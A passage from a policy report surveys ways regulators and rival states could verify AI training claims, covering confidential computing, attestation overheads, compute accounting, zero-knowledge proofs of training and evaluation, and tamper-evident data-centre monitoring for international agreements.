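Shavit's design needs a separate group of trusted computers, whereas *confidential computing* is meant to make the developer's own chips trustworthy. A sealed processor, or *trusted execution environment*, encrypts the code and data it works on so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change them. It also signs a report, or *attestation*, that identifies the software it loaded. The signature traces back to the chip's maker, so an outsider can check it remotely.

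Suppose a developer wants to prove that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer and the regulator agree on a training program that counts its own operations, and both record the program's fingerprint. The developer then runs the program on its own data in sealed processors. The regulator receives a signed report that the program with that fingerprint ran and counted 8 × 10^25 operations, but does not see the data or the weights.

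The regulator has to know what the program does, because an attestation identifies software but does not show that it counts correctly. Someone the regulator trusts must therefore read the code, which may reveal training methods. To limit what is revealed, an auditor could read the code at the developer's offices, or the developer could separate the counting code from the rest.

Confidential computing now slows training modestly on a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200 chips took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a model that has about 43 billion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. The extra time went to encrypting data sent between the chips. When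 the 41-billion-parameter model used shorter, 8-bit numbers, which normally speed up training, the increase rose to 24%. A 13% increase in training time would add about $9 million to the cost of a $70 million run.

The overhead would probably be higher for a frontier run. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, used one server and did not measure the overhead of attestation or test whether the protection holds. In confidential mode, chips also cannot send data directly to chips in other servers and must use a slower route, which could greatly slow a run spread over thousands of servers. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 chips, but a run on 25,000 chips would fill about 350 such racks. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested running models rather than training them, reports 11.5%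 to 20.2% less output on a single older chip in confidential mode.

Physical security is a more serious weakness. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how someone with physical access to a machine could defeat the latest protections from all three chipmakers. A developer always has that access in its own data centre, so a regulator would have to add seals, cameras or inspections, or rely on the company's fear of being caught.

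Sealing the whole run may not be necessary. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a hybrid method for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. Ordinary chips do the training and record fingerprints at intervals, and a sealed processor later repeats only the parts the checker selects. This avoids most of the slowdown, but like Shavit's scheme, it depends on the checker selecting enough parts.

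Sealed processors can also keep a model's weights and an evaluator's questions confidential during a test. The *Attestable Audits* (2025) prototype loads the weights, a test program and the questions into a sealed environment, then publishes the results with a proof that ties them to the fingerprints of all three. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the questions can be hidden from the developer. That might ease the European Commission's worry that a company's logs could reveal the Commission's tests. Three standard benchmarks cost 21.7 times as much to run this way as on an AI chip, mostly because the prototype used ordinary processors.

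#### Proving that a run did not happen

It is harder to prove that a developer has *not* done a run above the threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which the developer accounts for everything its chips did and shows that the total matches the chips' capacity.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If signed reports cover small runs that add up to 3.0 × 10^25, only about 10^24 operations are missing, far too few for a secret run of 10^25. But if the chips could have reached 50% utilisation, their capacity was 3.8 × 10^25 and the gap is about 8 × 10^24, nearly enough for such a run. The check therefore depends on a good estimate of what the chips could have achieved. The developer also has to account for all its work, including experiments far below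 the threshold, although sealed processors could keep the contents of that work private.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. It does not depend on trusting a chip or its maker.

A company can prove to a checker that one training step on a particular batch of data turned a model's old weights into its new ones, without revealing the data or either set of weights. It first sends *commitments*, which work like the fingerprints above, for the old weights, the data and the new weights. It then translates the training step into a very long list of equations, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them and match the commitments. During the proof, the company must answer random challenges from the checker, or from a formula that stands in for the checker. If its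 claim is false, it has only a negligible chance of passing. A proof for a whole run would link many such steps.

Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why. Chipmakers design AI chips for approximate arithmetic with short numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often with numbers of about 256 bits, and must cover every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because the software handles the model's layers one at a time.

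Researchers have proved training steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these proofs for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the same system, since renamed VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues list proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a $70 million run would cost around $70 billion. This estimate is crude because frontier training changes every weight and proof methods keep improving, but the methods would have to improve enormously before anyone could prove a full frontier run.

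Proving something about the finished model takes less computation than proving the training itself. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before an auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot tailor the model to the test. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system for proving training that needed about 15 minutes per training step, even for a small image-recognition network.

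The proof could let a regulator confirm some test results without access to the model, but it would not show how much compute the run used or which data went into it. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which many frontier developers keep secret. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and that copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

Zero-knowledge proofs would be excessive for an ordinary training notification, since a regulator can check a compute total against the chip-hours on a cloud bill. They make more sense for a few narrow claims about valuable secrets, where neither an auditor nor a sealed chip is acceptable.

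### What the methods leave open

A regulator can confirm every figure in a notification and still not know whether the run is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that officials might establish beyond doubt that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, or scored below a set level on a risk test, but somebody would still have to work out whether that limit addresses the actual concern. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, partly on virus research, could be more dangerous than a larger one trained on legal documents. Sealed processors and proofs can guarantee that a test ran correctly, but not that it tested for the right things.

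A fingerprint or commitment also covers only one exact set of weights. If the developer later fine-tunes the model, the earlier result no longer applies to the version in use, so the regulator needs either a new check or a rule about which changes require one.

These methods also cannot replace early notice. They examine work that chips are doing or have done, while a company's plans for next month can be learned only from its documents and employees. Technical checks are more useful for checking afterwards whether a notification was accurate. If a company announced a run of 10^26 operations and its chip-hours suggest 3 × 10^26, officials have good reason to ask about that run without having collected details of every other one.

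### Why rival states need stronger guarantees

A company that lies to its own regulator can be fined or prosecuted, and its employees may report it. Officials can demand its cloud bills, question its staff and visit its data centre. Ansari rates cloud records and physical inspection as usable today, and they may be enough for domestic oversight. A technical check then only needs to make cheating risky, so a method that misses some runs can still deter companies.

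When rival states check each other's training runs, the government under inspection may be the one breaking the rules, and it controls the police, the courts and perhaps the chip factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore assumes opponents that may spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. Errors also have worse consequences, because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly exceeds it could fall behind in military power, which a fine cannot repair.

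Secrecy also matters more between rival governments. An American developer might let its own government read a security plan, but neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other's inspectors study its best models. Treaties therefore have the greatest need for methods that hide a run's contents, but Ansari finds that these methods are also the least mature. He cites one estimate that the necessary chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. He suggests aiming for hardware that clearly shows tampering rather than hardware that prevents it, an approach closer to how the IAEA checks nuclear sites.

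Baker and colleagues would combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. If three of these each had a 60% chance of exposing a violation, and a state that evaded one was no more likely to evade the others, together they would expose it about 94% of the time. But a well-prepared state might evade several at once, so the true figure would be lower.

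Each side may distrust the equipment, suspecting that the other has hidden something in a chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and fingerprints everything that passes. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so the inspected side can see that only fingerprints reach the other side. The inspecting side can later pick records at random and have the originals checked in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same arithmetic as for the chips.

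Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they expect a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of a monitored data centre, but would not directly prevent the run. It also would not help with undeclared data centres, which a state would still have to find through satellite images, informants and its intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based checks until research advances substantially, while whistleblower and interview programmes need little new technology. An agreement between rivals signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on information from people.
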